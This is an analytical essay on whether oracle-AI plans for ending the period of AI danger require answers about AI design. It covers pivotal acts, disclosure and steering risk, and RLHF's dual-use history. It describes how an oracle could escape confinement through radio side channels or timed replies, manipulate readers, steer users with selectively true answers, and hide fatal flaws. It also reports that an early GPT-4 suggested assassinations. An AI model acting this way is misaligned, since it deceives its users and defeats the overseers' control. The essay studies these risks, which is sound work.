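# Using an oracle AI to end the period of AI danger: do all such plans require answers about AI design?

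## Oracles, the acute risk period and pivotal acts

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. Some people have proposed using a very capable oracle to end the period in which anyone might build an AI that destroys humanity. Its users would ask, for instance, how to build a more powerful AI that reliably does what its builders intend, or how to detect secret AI projects, and would then act on the answers themselves. The plan is attractive because an AI that only answers questions seems easier to control than one that acts. But the most useful answers appear to be about AI design, and these could also help someone build the kind of AI the plan is meant to prevent.

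### Oracles and genies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the standard academic treatment, defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A user might ask it which compounds would stop a particular strain of tuberculosis from growing. The oracle returns a list, perhaps with reasons. Chemists then have to make the compounds, test them and decide whether to give them to anyone.

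A genie, also Bostrom's term, is an AI that carries out tasks its users assign. Given the same disease, a genie might order the materials, run the laboratory and deliver the drug. Arbital's *Oracle*, a page on a now inactive website of explanatory articles, classifies oracles as a subtype of genies, presumably because answering a question is a limited task. The difference still matters for these plans because, with an oracle, people carry out every step outside the conversation. The main reason to want an oracle is that they can stop after reading its answer.

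The oracle in these proposals is also general, able to answer hard questions in science and engineering that its users could not answer alone. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives calculators as an example of a narrow superintelligent oracle. A pocket calculator answers arithmetic questions better than any person, but no one expects it to end the period of AI danger.

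Researchers dispute whether such a machine would be safe. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable problems with every method of control they examined, and cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs free to act. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hopeful in *Dreams of Friendliness*. According to LessWrong's summary of his argument, an oracle has to select correct beliefs from a great many incorrect ones, and in doing so it is already pursuing a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might have reason to seize resources outside its box. Even if somebody solved these problems and built an oracle that answers truthfully and does nothing else, other people could still build dangerous AI.

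### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time when some group could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, and nothing reliably prevents them from doing so. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines it more broadly, as any time when it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI. On the narrower definition, the period ends when either no group can build such an AI any longer or something reliably stops the groups that can.

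The acute risk period is central to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. Reasoning backwards from a good long-run future, MIRI argued that people who try to settle that future in a hurry will probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity first needs a stable period in which to think. The acute risk has to end before that period can begin, because nobody deliberates well when a catastrophe may be a few years away. MIRI expected that someone would need a "risk-mitigating technology" to end the acute risk. It thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have early AI systems carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

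MIRI did not name the technology. In the comments on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a reader asked for examples and guessed at whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer) and the enhancement of human intelligence. The post itself corrects a common misreading by explaining that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things go well, not MIRI's own programme for building AI. In the terms used above, MIRI had a genie in mind. The oracle proposals keep the rest of the sequence but replace the genie with a machine that tells people how to do the work.

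Building a safe oracle does not by itself end the acute risk period. Suppose one company builds a perfectly honest oracle and uses it to design drugs, while a competitor with similar chips and knowledge of the same published research prefers to build an AI that acts on its own. The oracle does nothing to stop the competitor. Bostrom also holds, in Grace's summary, that the ability to make a good oracle probably allows one to make a generally capable AI, so by the time one group has an oracle, other groups are unlikely to be far from building something more dangerous.

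Yudkowsky put this argument most forcefully in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Graphics processors, the chips that run AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He therefore expects that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five more groups will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker groups. Building a system that is safe because it is weak doesn't change this. He compares it to building a sponge, which is also safe but doesn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

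Yudkowsky does not derive the figures of two years and five groups, and both are open to doubt. Secrecy or the cost of computing could lengthen the interval, and theft could shorten it. But the argument depends only on the much weaker claim that somebody follows before anything is in place to stop them. The argument would fail if every capable group could be relied on to hold back indefinitely. Yudkowsky replies that restraint among the large actors only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

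Some people now advocate a halt of that general kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states stop advancing AI capabilities before anyone creates systems able to automate AI research. States could attempt this without an oracle, so using one is not the only alternative to doing nothing. But an agreement would still need a way to find out who is breaking it, which is one of the things people have wanted to ask an oracle about.

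### What counts as a pivotal act

If a safe oracle is not enough by itself, somebody has to use it to do something large, usually called a pivotal act. The term comes from Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2015. The page now defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year horizon is meant to exclude almost everything. Curing cancer would be a great achievement, but it fails the test, as do proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market, because the world would still face the same danger from AI afterwards.

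Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he expected people to stretch it and wanted to stop them. In his account, someone proposes a project, learns that it matters less than they had thought, and then finds a chain of consequences by which it could still be "relevant". His example is a researcher with a grant for AI safety who writes about unemployed truck drivers because he knows he can finish that paper. When challenged, the researcher says that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if each link is true, truck drivers' jobs are one small input to economic growth among very many, so the effect on the final outcome is tiny. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about an oracle that could only prove theorems.

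Yudkowsky also illustrates the definition with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are harmless, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a fatal one. The dealing continues until an ace or a card that stops the game turns up. Dealing one per cent more slowly changes nothing important. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable, but Yudkowsky does not count it as pivotal. He does count a card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent. He does not say where the line falls between these cases, so the definition classifies extreme cases well but leaves many intermediate ones unclear.

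Arbital's examples of potential pivotal acts include preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only for a time, and raising human intelligence well beyond its present maximum. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies only as a borderline case. So whether a plan to ask an oracle for a monitoring system aims at a pivotal act depends on how completely the system would stop dangerous projects and for how long.

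The meaning of "pivotal" has narrowed since 2015. At first it covered any event that would decide the far future, including an AI destroying humanity. Researchers then found that they mostly wanted to discuss the actions that would secure a good outcome, and had no precise word for them. By late 2021 "pivotal" referred only to good events, and the page now uses the term "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones. Readers who don't know this can misread older discussions, in which an AI taking over the universe could count as a pivotal event.

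A second change in the term's meaning was less deliberate. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) describes first hearing people discuss the term in 2020 and seeing it spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. It suggests that most people had probably picked up the term from context without reading the definition, and says they had begun to apply it to anything that delays advanced AI for a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if a second plan makes use of it. Without such a plan, the delay only postpones the danger. But if some other project will certainly succeed provided humanity survives for six more years, a six-year delay is enough.

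Other commenters disliked the whole idea. One argued that the term draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic deeds. He pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power station safe mainly by adding many layers of protection, and seldom by one decisive intervention. The reply was that AI is a new kind of event, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future unless people deliberately bring one about. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a position closer to the critic's. It recommends that many people and institutions share the work of changing course, even though this is harder to coordinate, because a single actor would have to take more extreme risks.

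This objection has force against a plan in which one group does everything, but less against the requirement that a plan end the acute risk period. In the comments on the 2022 post, its author notes that many proposals sound somewhat helpful, yet all of them together may still not end that period. An oracle's users could ask for twenty modest things instead of one enormous thing, but they would still have to explain how the twenty would together be enough.

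### The uploaded researchers

Yudkowsky's best example of a pivotal act that falls short of final victory involves a genie. Its builders have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular-scale machines. They tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, then use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

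At that ratio, a single day outside gives each researcher about 27 years of work, and a century takes less than four days. The fifty still have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get a powerful AI to pursue what its builders intend. They might fail, but they would have time to check their work. Without the uploads, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal because it would create the only uploads in existence, and because decades or centuries of unhurried research could plausibly determine on their own whether the eventual AI is good or ruinous.

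The example also shows that a pivotal act need not end the acute risk period, though people often treat the two as the same. Uploading the researchers meets Arbital's definition because it greatly improves the odds, but the day after the upload any other laboratory can still build a dangerous AI. The period ends only when the researchers have produced something and somebody has used it. In debates about oracles, people usually mean an act that ends the period, and plans that use an oracle have to meet that standard.

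### The plan in five steps

If an oracle replaces the genie, the only change to the story is that the machine can tell people how to build the scanner but can't build it itself. Every plan of this type then has the same five steps.

1. Ask. The users choose a question whose answer they believe would let them end the acute risk period.
2. Receive. The oracle returns an answer, which might be a blueprint, a proof, a program or a course of action.
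3. Check. The users satisfy themselves that the answer is correct and that following it will do what they want and nothing worse.
4. Build or enact. They construct the device, train the new AI, or persuade governments to adopt the policy.
5. End the period. The result prevents anyone, anywhere, from building an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity.

The weakest of the five steps limits how well the whole plan can work. An answer that nobody can check is of little use to careful people, and one that takes thirty years to carry out may come too late. People also disagree about whether a group that had the world's only oracle for six months could complete all five steps before others caught up.

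The question put to the oracle determines what kind of knowledge it returns, which constrains the rest of the plan. Two popular requests seem to require answers about AI design. Asking for an aligned successor, a more powerful AI that reliably pursues what its builders intend, means asking how to build AI. Asking how to detect dangerous AI projects seems to require an account of what makes a project dangerous, and that account might help someone build a dangerous AI. Even a request for a brain scanner, which concerns neurons and instruments, could lead to knowledge of AI design. Arbital also lists, among the possible existential catastrophes, a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the brain's own algorithms and quickly leads to an AI built on them.

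The guarded definition of a pivotal act makes the problem hard. If any helpful answer counted, people could ask an oracle about tuberculosis and never need to ask it about AI. When the answer has to end the acute risk period, harmless questions are much harder to find. It is an open question whether any exist, and whether the "ask" step must be about AI design.

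## What AI-design knowledge is, and two ways an answer about it can be dangerous

AI-design knowledge is knowledge of how to build, train, aim, inspect or improve AI systems. Answers about AI design differ a good deal in what they let a reader do. A method that halves the cost of training is useful to anyone who wants a stronger AI, while a test for whether an AI is lying mostly interests people who are worried about that possibility. Whether a plan needs dangerous answers therefore depends on which part of this knowledge it needs and how an answer could do harm.

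### Four kinds of knowledge

AI-design knowledge divides roughly into four kinds:

- how to make a system more capable, for instance with a better training method or a more efficient use of chips;
- how to aim a system, so that it pursues what its builders intend;
- how to inspect or test a system, for instance by working out what its internal parts compute or by trying to provoke it into misbehaving;
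- how to detect or stop a system, including one that somebody else is building in secret.

This division classifies knowledge by what it enables. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) instead classifies research by purpose, counting a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That is a sensible way to define a field of research, but it is less useful for an oracle's answers, because someone who steals an answer may not share the asker's good intentions. Answers should be judged by whether they are capability-relevant, meaning that they would help a reader build a more powerful AI, whatever the asker wanted them for.

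There is some reason to hope that many answers about aiming and inspecting are not capability-relevant. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that most AI research tries to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. A developer with a product to sell may be satisfied with a model that passes a test 99.9 per cent of the time, but a safety researcher wants to know about the other 0.1 per cent. A reckless developer has little use for a long study of those rare failures. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that certain safety advances give hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share despite being competitors.

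### Where the borders blur

Other safety advances do give their users an advantage. A 2023 post, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, argues that alignment is a type of capability, since a brilliant AI that doesn't do what its owner wants is useless to the owner. ("Dual-use" research can serve both good and bad ends.) A better way of aiming AI will therefore attract people who have no interest in safety, and they will use it for its intended purpose, which is to make AI do what its owner wants.

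The post distinguishes this from cases where other people want only a component. Suppose a researcher needs an AI that copes with unusual inputs, as one step in a larger safety plan. Another developer can use that step alone to make an AI work in new settings. The post argues that safety researchers could affect capability despite being few, because few other people work on the relevant problems. It counts only about 50 papers on this sort of robustness at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022, and guesses that the equivalent of about ten competitors work on the sort that matters for superintelligence. Even as a guess, the second figure shows why comparing the number of safety researchers with the total number of AI researchers is misleading.

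Inspecting AI systems can also help developers make them more capable. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, discuss mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that a neural network has learned. It might reveal that an AI is deceiving its users, but it might also suggest better designs. They cite a team that found a way for models to handle longer texts and wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Still, they doubt that such accidental contributions speed up AI much, because so many people already try to improve capability on purpose. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, one respondent had a similar worry about research that predicts what future models will be able to do. That is only one person's opinion, but a developer who knows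 which abilities a larger model will have can also tell whether it is worth paying for.

Some people propose capability research for the sake of safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes making language models better at conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions, such as those of philosophy, where no one has the correct answers to check against. This makes the models more capable, but the justification is that it would help safety work more than other capability research does. In a simpler example of the overlap, from AI Safety Book's *Safety and general capabilities*, more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers. How far safety and capability improve together is partly an empirical question, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to answer for safety benchmarks.

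### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about this border concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate an AI's outputs, and training makes the AI more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. This is useful when people can recognise what they want but can't write it down exactly. Paul Christiano led some of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI as alignment research. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

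In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought researchers could hardly study the harder problems of alignment before trying the basic solution, and that several more ambitious proposals need the same machinery. He also thought the downside was small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well for commercial purposes and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they found out what it could do. His "wild" guess was that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

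A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from the older GPT-3 mainly because of RLHF. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed more of this effect to the chat format, easy access, and the public not having noticed how good the models already were.

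The critic and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that it might speed up advanced AI by a week or two. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The critic thought the $10 billion did three to five times as much harm as average AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Later the critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of how poor a product could be without RLHF. This is weak evidence, because it relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

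Another commenter argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefit. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* also recommends weighing the two, by asking how much a method improves alignment relative to how much it speeds up AI development. By that standard, it criticizes RLHF for helping a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

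Nobody can rerun those years without RLHF to settle the dispute, but Christiano's defence applies poorly to an oracle. It works only if each contribution is small and other people are likely to make it soon. The users of an oracle would be asking for something that neither they nor anyone else could work out in time. If the answer leaked, it could save a rival years of work, whereas Christiano and his critic were arguing about days or weeks.

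### Disclosure risk

An answer about AI design can be dangerous because of who learns it or because of how the oracle chose it. The literature has no settled names for these dangers, so the first is called "disclosure risk" here and the second "steering risk".

Disclosure risk is the risk that a true answer reaches someone who uses it to build a dangerous AI. It is a special case of what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) calls an information hazard, which is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A correct blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is one example. Bostrom deliberately excludes harm from false information, such as a faulty blueprint that leads to an explosion in the builder's workshop.

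Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even a demonstration that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a powerful possibility that is already public. An oracle might add nothing to the published research on AI except the remark that one neglected method works, and this could be the most valuable sentence in the field. Locking away the file doesn't help if an employee remembers the sentence. Clumsy secrecy can make things worse, since a rival who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having.

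An answer about AI design can do harm even if the person who obtains it isn't malicious. Bostrom distinguishes information that strengthens an enemy from progress that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands because it can easily lead to accidents or abuse. Knowledge of how to build powerful AI is dangerous in both ways. A well-meaning company that underestimates how hard alignment is could do as much damage with it as a hostile state.

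Knowledge of how to aim an AI can also be dangerous, because it makes AI obedient to whoever has that knowledge. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem, where the principal is the person an AI serves. They describe an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had been trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. *Position* (2026) similarly warns that censors could exploit alignment methods to control what people read. It still opposes halting alignment research, because badly aligned systems also hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that some alignment work may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and asks that technical papers include a short assessment of that risk.

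This doesn't justify secrecy in general. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because ignorance also has dangers, often greater ones. Ignoring the hazard is much harder to justify when an answer would let any large laboratory build a superintelligence.

### Steering risk

Steering risk is the risk that the oracle chooses its answer to serve ends its users do not share. Bostrom also treats this separately, using the term "artificial intelligence hazard" for threats that come from a program's cleverness. He mentions that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might persuade people to do its bidding.

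The oracle could lie, but it may not have to, because most difficult practical questions have many correct answers. If a thousand designs for a power station would work, the oracle can pick the one that needs a large new computing centre next door and still tell its users only true things about that design.

The same thing can happen with predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses forecasts that affect what they forecast. Suppose a finance minister asks whether a bank will fail next month. If the oracle answers yes, depositors hear of it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If it answers no, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would be correct if given, so requiring the oracle to predict accurately doesn't determine which one it gives. An oracle whose goal was long-run accuracy would even have a reason to prefer answers that make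 the world more predictable.

An oracle can, however, predict what its answer will do without choosing the answer for that reason. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on this distinction. According to the paper, training can select for outputs that quietly steer the world, so it proposes a predictor whose training never depends on the effects of its answers. Such a predictor could still describe other people's deceptions and the effects of its own outputs as facts about the world.

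### Each risk without the other

A perfectly honest oracle with no goals of its own still carries disclosure risk. Its users might ask how to train an AI more cheaply, and an engineer might then take the answer to a competitor. The oracle's honesty would only make the stolen answer more reliable.

Suppose three people read an answer in a sealed room, build an AI from it and burn every copy of the answer, so that no outsider learns anything. If the oracle chose the design so that the new AI would serve the oracle's ends, the three people have still built a dangerous AI.

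Precautions against one risk can increase the other. The obvious way to catch a slanted answer is to show it to more experts, but each expert might leak it. Guest and colleagues face the same difficulty with ordinary research. They suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards, but concede that this makes the findings harder to scrutinise and will often be the wrong choice.

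### Six questions

The table below applies these distinctions to six questions someone might ask an oracle. The ratings are rough judgements, and they assume that other groups could use a leaked answer and that nobody has established what the oracle wants, if anything.

| Question | Kind of knowledge | Disclosure risk | Steering risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trick would train the same AI with a tenth of the computing power? | Making systems more capable | High: easy to copy and useful to every developer | Low to moderate: users can measure the saving, but may miss other effects on the AI |
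| What is a proof of this old theorem? | Usually none of the four | Very low for most theorems | Very low if a simple program can check the proof |
| What is wrong with our safety plan? | Inspecting, often also aiming | Moderate: it exposes weaknesses and may suggest useful repairs | High: it can list real but minor flaws and omit the fatal one |
| How can we track every advanced AI chip? | Detecting and stopping | Low to moderate: it says little about building AI, but helps people evade the scheme | Moderate: the scheme may contain a deliberate gap |
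| How can we scan a whole human brain in detail? | None on its face | Uncertain, perhaps high | Moderate: users can test the scanner, but may miss subtle errors in the scans |
| What is the full code of an aligned AI? | Making capable and aiming | Very high | Very high |

The subject of a question is a poor guide to its disclosure risk. Bostrom lists neuroscience, the foundations of probability theory and semiconductor physics among the fields that may help the pioneers of AI. So a brain scan could help somebody build an AI, and so could a proof of a theorem about learning, though a proof of a theorem about prime numbers probably couldn't.

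Asking an oracle to critique a safety plan can be dangerous, even though it seems the most harmless of the questions about AI because it asks only for faults. Bostrom observes that the better defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions help an adversary. If the critique explains how to fix a fault, it may also help a developer who had held back because of that fault. Omissions are a particular concern, because if the oracle finds nine faults and its users correct all nine, they will be more confident in the plan even if there is a tenth.

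If the oracle provides an AI's full code, the danger from theft depends heavily on whether the thief can change the AI's aims. If not, a stolen copy may keep doing what its original builders intended, which would limit the damage. But if an engineer can replace the part that contains the aims, the thief can use a very powerful AI for any purpose. The legitimate users would also have to find out what aims the oracle had put in the code, which might be longer than they could ever read.

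## The argument that only dangerous answers are useful enough

If the full code of an aligned AI did what its users hoped, it would do more to end the acute risk period than any other answer in the table above. It also has the worst ratings for disclosure risk and steering risk. Some people think that whatever makes an answer powerful enough to end the period also makes it dangerous. If they are right, the users of an oracle can't avoid this tradeoff by asking a cleverer question.

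### Four premises

The argument comes mostly from Yudkowsky, who made it in pieces. The four premises below are a reconstruction and not his own summary.

1. To end the acute risk period, an answer must itself change the outcome. It isn't enough to add a little to a common pool, such as the world's stock of mathematics.
2. The answer must therefore give the people who hold it a power far beyond present tools.
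3. Anything that powerful is an AI, or needs an AI to design or run it.
4. Instructions good enough to build such a thing also teach their readers how to build a dangerous AI.

Any answer useful enough to end the period of AI danger is therefore dangerous. A harmless answer, such as a recipe for a tuberculosis drug, does not meet the requirement in the first premise.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's best illustration is Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this would help. Bob begins by pointing out that the AI's safety depends on how well its builders can give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, a goal that is hard to state precisely.

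Alice decides to confine the machine instead of relying on its goals. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in its circuits also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber, and a clever enough AI might exploit this. Alice adds three layers of simulation, so that the AI knows nothing about the hardware it runs on. Bob then worries that the AI will manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice won't tell it that people exist, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits, each a yes or no. Bob notices that the AI could still send information by choosing when to reply, so Alice fixes the time of each reply.

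Bob now asks what anyone could do with such a short answer. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. The answer is one bit long and could matter enormously, which is why Bob doesn't trust it. If the builders got the oracle's goals wrong, it could pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI later. Alice doubts the oracle could cooperate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, but Bob says there is proof that it could.

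Alice's last design takes this choice away from the AI. The users pick a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms that is enough to derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A simple verifier checks the proof and prints 0 or 1. Thermite, which can melt steel, then destroys the verifier, and nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless.

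Alice protests that the box could tell them whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that if MIRI had owned the box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. According to Bob, MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, and very little wondering whether a theorem they have already written down is provable.

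So Alice lets the oracle suggest theorems. It might show them the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors with the same goals as itself. This would help MIRI, but Bob is frightened again. The oracle can now convey much more to its users and has many ways to influence the design of future AIs. It could hide a fatal flaw in the framework it proposes, such as a weakness to blackmail, or to offers in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward dominates an agent's decisions. The proof could still be valid, because it only shows that the theorem is true, and the theorem may not cover the flaw.

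Bob's estimate of a week or a month is weak evidence about safety research in general, because it is about one small organisation with an unusual interest in mathematics. In the definition of a pivotal act, now on LessWrong, Yudkowsky also accepts that a reader may still think of a spectacularly clever use for the box, in which case MIRI would treat it as a high research priority.

A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests that the box is less limited than it looks, and compares it to a solver for satisfiability problems, which ask whether any setting of a list of yes-or-no variables makes a formula true. Destroying the solution doesn't keep it from the users if the AI always does its best to answer. They can ask whether any solution starts with 1, then ask about each later digit in turn. They could get a million-bit design with about a million questions, provided they could specify exactly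 what the design had to do. But an AI that sometimes declined to answer could rule out some solutions and steer its users to the one it preferred. The box is therefore safest when people ask it few questions and don't build anything from the answers.

Bob's objections all concern steering risk. If he knew that the oracle was honest and had no aims of its own, he would have no reason to fear its theorems. Premise 4 would still apply, because an honest outline of a powerful AI is at least as useful to a thief as a dishonest one. The dialogue and the four premises therefore support similar conclusions for different reasons, and making the oracle trustworthy answers only the argument in the dialogue.

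### The claim that no weak pivotal acts exist

The dialogue is about one kind of machine, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky claims more generally that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would stop any other AI from destroying the world a year later. People often ask him why nobody restricts AI to some task that sounds safe. He says the reason is almost always that the task requires dangerously powerful thinking or, more often, that performing it wouldn't stop a rival laboratory.

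Yudkowsky uses destroying every graphics processor in the world as an example of how much power a pivotal act needs. He doesn't recommend doing this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. But he thinks many proposals for making AI safe would not work on an AI capable of it.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that people can't solve the problem today, because they face opponents of about equal ability who don't want it solved. If they turn to an AI, it must be for something they weren't close to working out themselves. An AI that can do this is too capable for weakness to keep it safe. He compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while somebody maintains the conditions that prevent a meltdown. He also thinks its builders couldn't confine its abilities to the one task, since any method good enough to drive red cars will also drive blue ones.

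*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the central passage of this argument and agrees with it, though the post opposes plans in which a single actor carries out a pivotal act. But even if people can't do something now, it may not follow that only a very powerful AI could do it. People may be falling just short, or may lack only one narrow skill, and Yudkowsky doesn't show that every skill that would stop a rival laboratory is both broad and dangerous.

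The claim also concerns how powerful the AI has to be, not the subject of its answers. Suppose somebody built a very powerful oracle, made it safe by good design, and got plans from it for a machine that scans brains. Those plans might contain no AI-design knowledge, and Yudkowsky could still be right about weak pivotal acts, since this oracle isn't weak. The claim therefore supports premise 2, that the answer must confer great power, but premises 3 and 4 need separate arguments.

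### How much safer an oracle has to be

An oracle that is less useful than a genie could still be better to build if it is sufficiently safer. Bob accepts this in the Arbital dialogue, but asks how much safer an oracle would be. If it were only 0.01 per cent safer than a genie, or 99.9 per cent as difficult to build, he thinks the gain would not be worth the lower chance of protecting the world.

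To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose that a safely built genie would end the acute risk period 80 per cent of the time and a safely built oracle 20 per cent of the time. If the chance of building the genie safely is *g* and the chance of building the oracle safely is *o*, the genie project succeeds with probability 0.8*g* and the oracle project with probability 0.2*o*. The oracle is therefore the better choice only if *o* is more than four times *g*. Builders with a 10 per cent chance of making a safe genie would need more than a 40 per cent chance of making a safe oracle. If their chance with the genie were above 25 per cent, even an oracle that was certain to be safe would be the worse choice.

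This calculation leaves out the harm done by failures, so it counts an oracle that gives a useless answer the same as a genie that kills everyone. Alice makes this point about her computer on the Moon. She admits that it is less useful than a genie if it works, but thinks it is much less dangerous if it doesn't.

To take failures into account, suppose the builders have a 20 per cent chance of making a safe genie and a 40 per cent chance of making a safe oracle. The oracle is only twice as likely to be safe, so by the simple rule they should build the genie. Now suppose that an unsafe genie always destroys humanity, while an unsafe oracle does so a quarter of the time, because its users may notice something wrong or fail to act on the answer. If a project neither ends the period nor destroys humanity, people face the same danger as before and survive it with probability *b*. The chance of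 survival is then

- with the genie, 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2*b*), or 0.16 + 0.04*b*;
- with the oracle, 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8*b*) + 0.6 × 0.75*b*, or 0.08 + 0.77*b*.

| Chance of survival with neither machine (*b*) | With the genie project | With the oracle project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 8% |
| 5% | 16% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 31% |

The oracle project becomes the better choice when *b* rises above about 11 per cent. If *b* is 30 per cent, trying to build the genie is much worse than building nothing, and trying to build the oracle is barely better. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely humanity is to survive anyway. Yudkowsky thinks this is very unlikely, and in *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept an AI that performs a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive anyway should find that risk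 appalling.

The numbers are also based on the assumption that an oracle's safety and usefulness are independent, when both depend on the question. Bob observes that an oracle that immediately writes the code for a genie is as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely. The provability box is close to the other extreme, since it might well be safe but nobody knows how to use it to end the period of AI danger. Choosing a more ambitious question to raise the 20 per cent may also lower the chance of safety. The calculation leaves out disclosure risk too, though somebody could steal an answer from a perfectly safe oracle.

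### Whether many small changes could be enough

Premise 1 requires a single answer to change the outcome. This requirement is rejected by the critic who compared AI safety to the layered protection of a nuclear power station in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. He expects developers to want alignment more as AI becomes more powerful, because aligned systems perform better and alignment theory helps to design competitive products. Pressures like this could move the world towards safety without any event that people would recognise as important at the time. He doesn't claim that commercial pressure alone would be enough. He also challenges the other side to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

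The main reply appears to come from Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, to whom a later commenter attributes these views. Bensinger thinks the challenge proves little because advanced AI has no close precedent, except perhaps the arrival of human intelligence. He argues that we can't use general rules about complex situations or heroism to recognize when a case is an exception.

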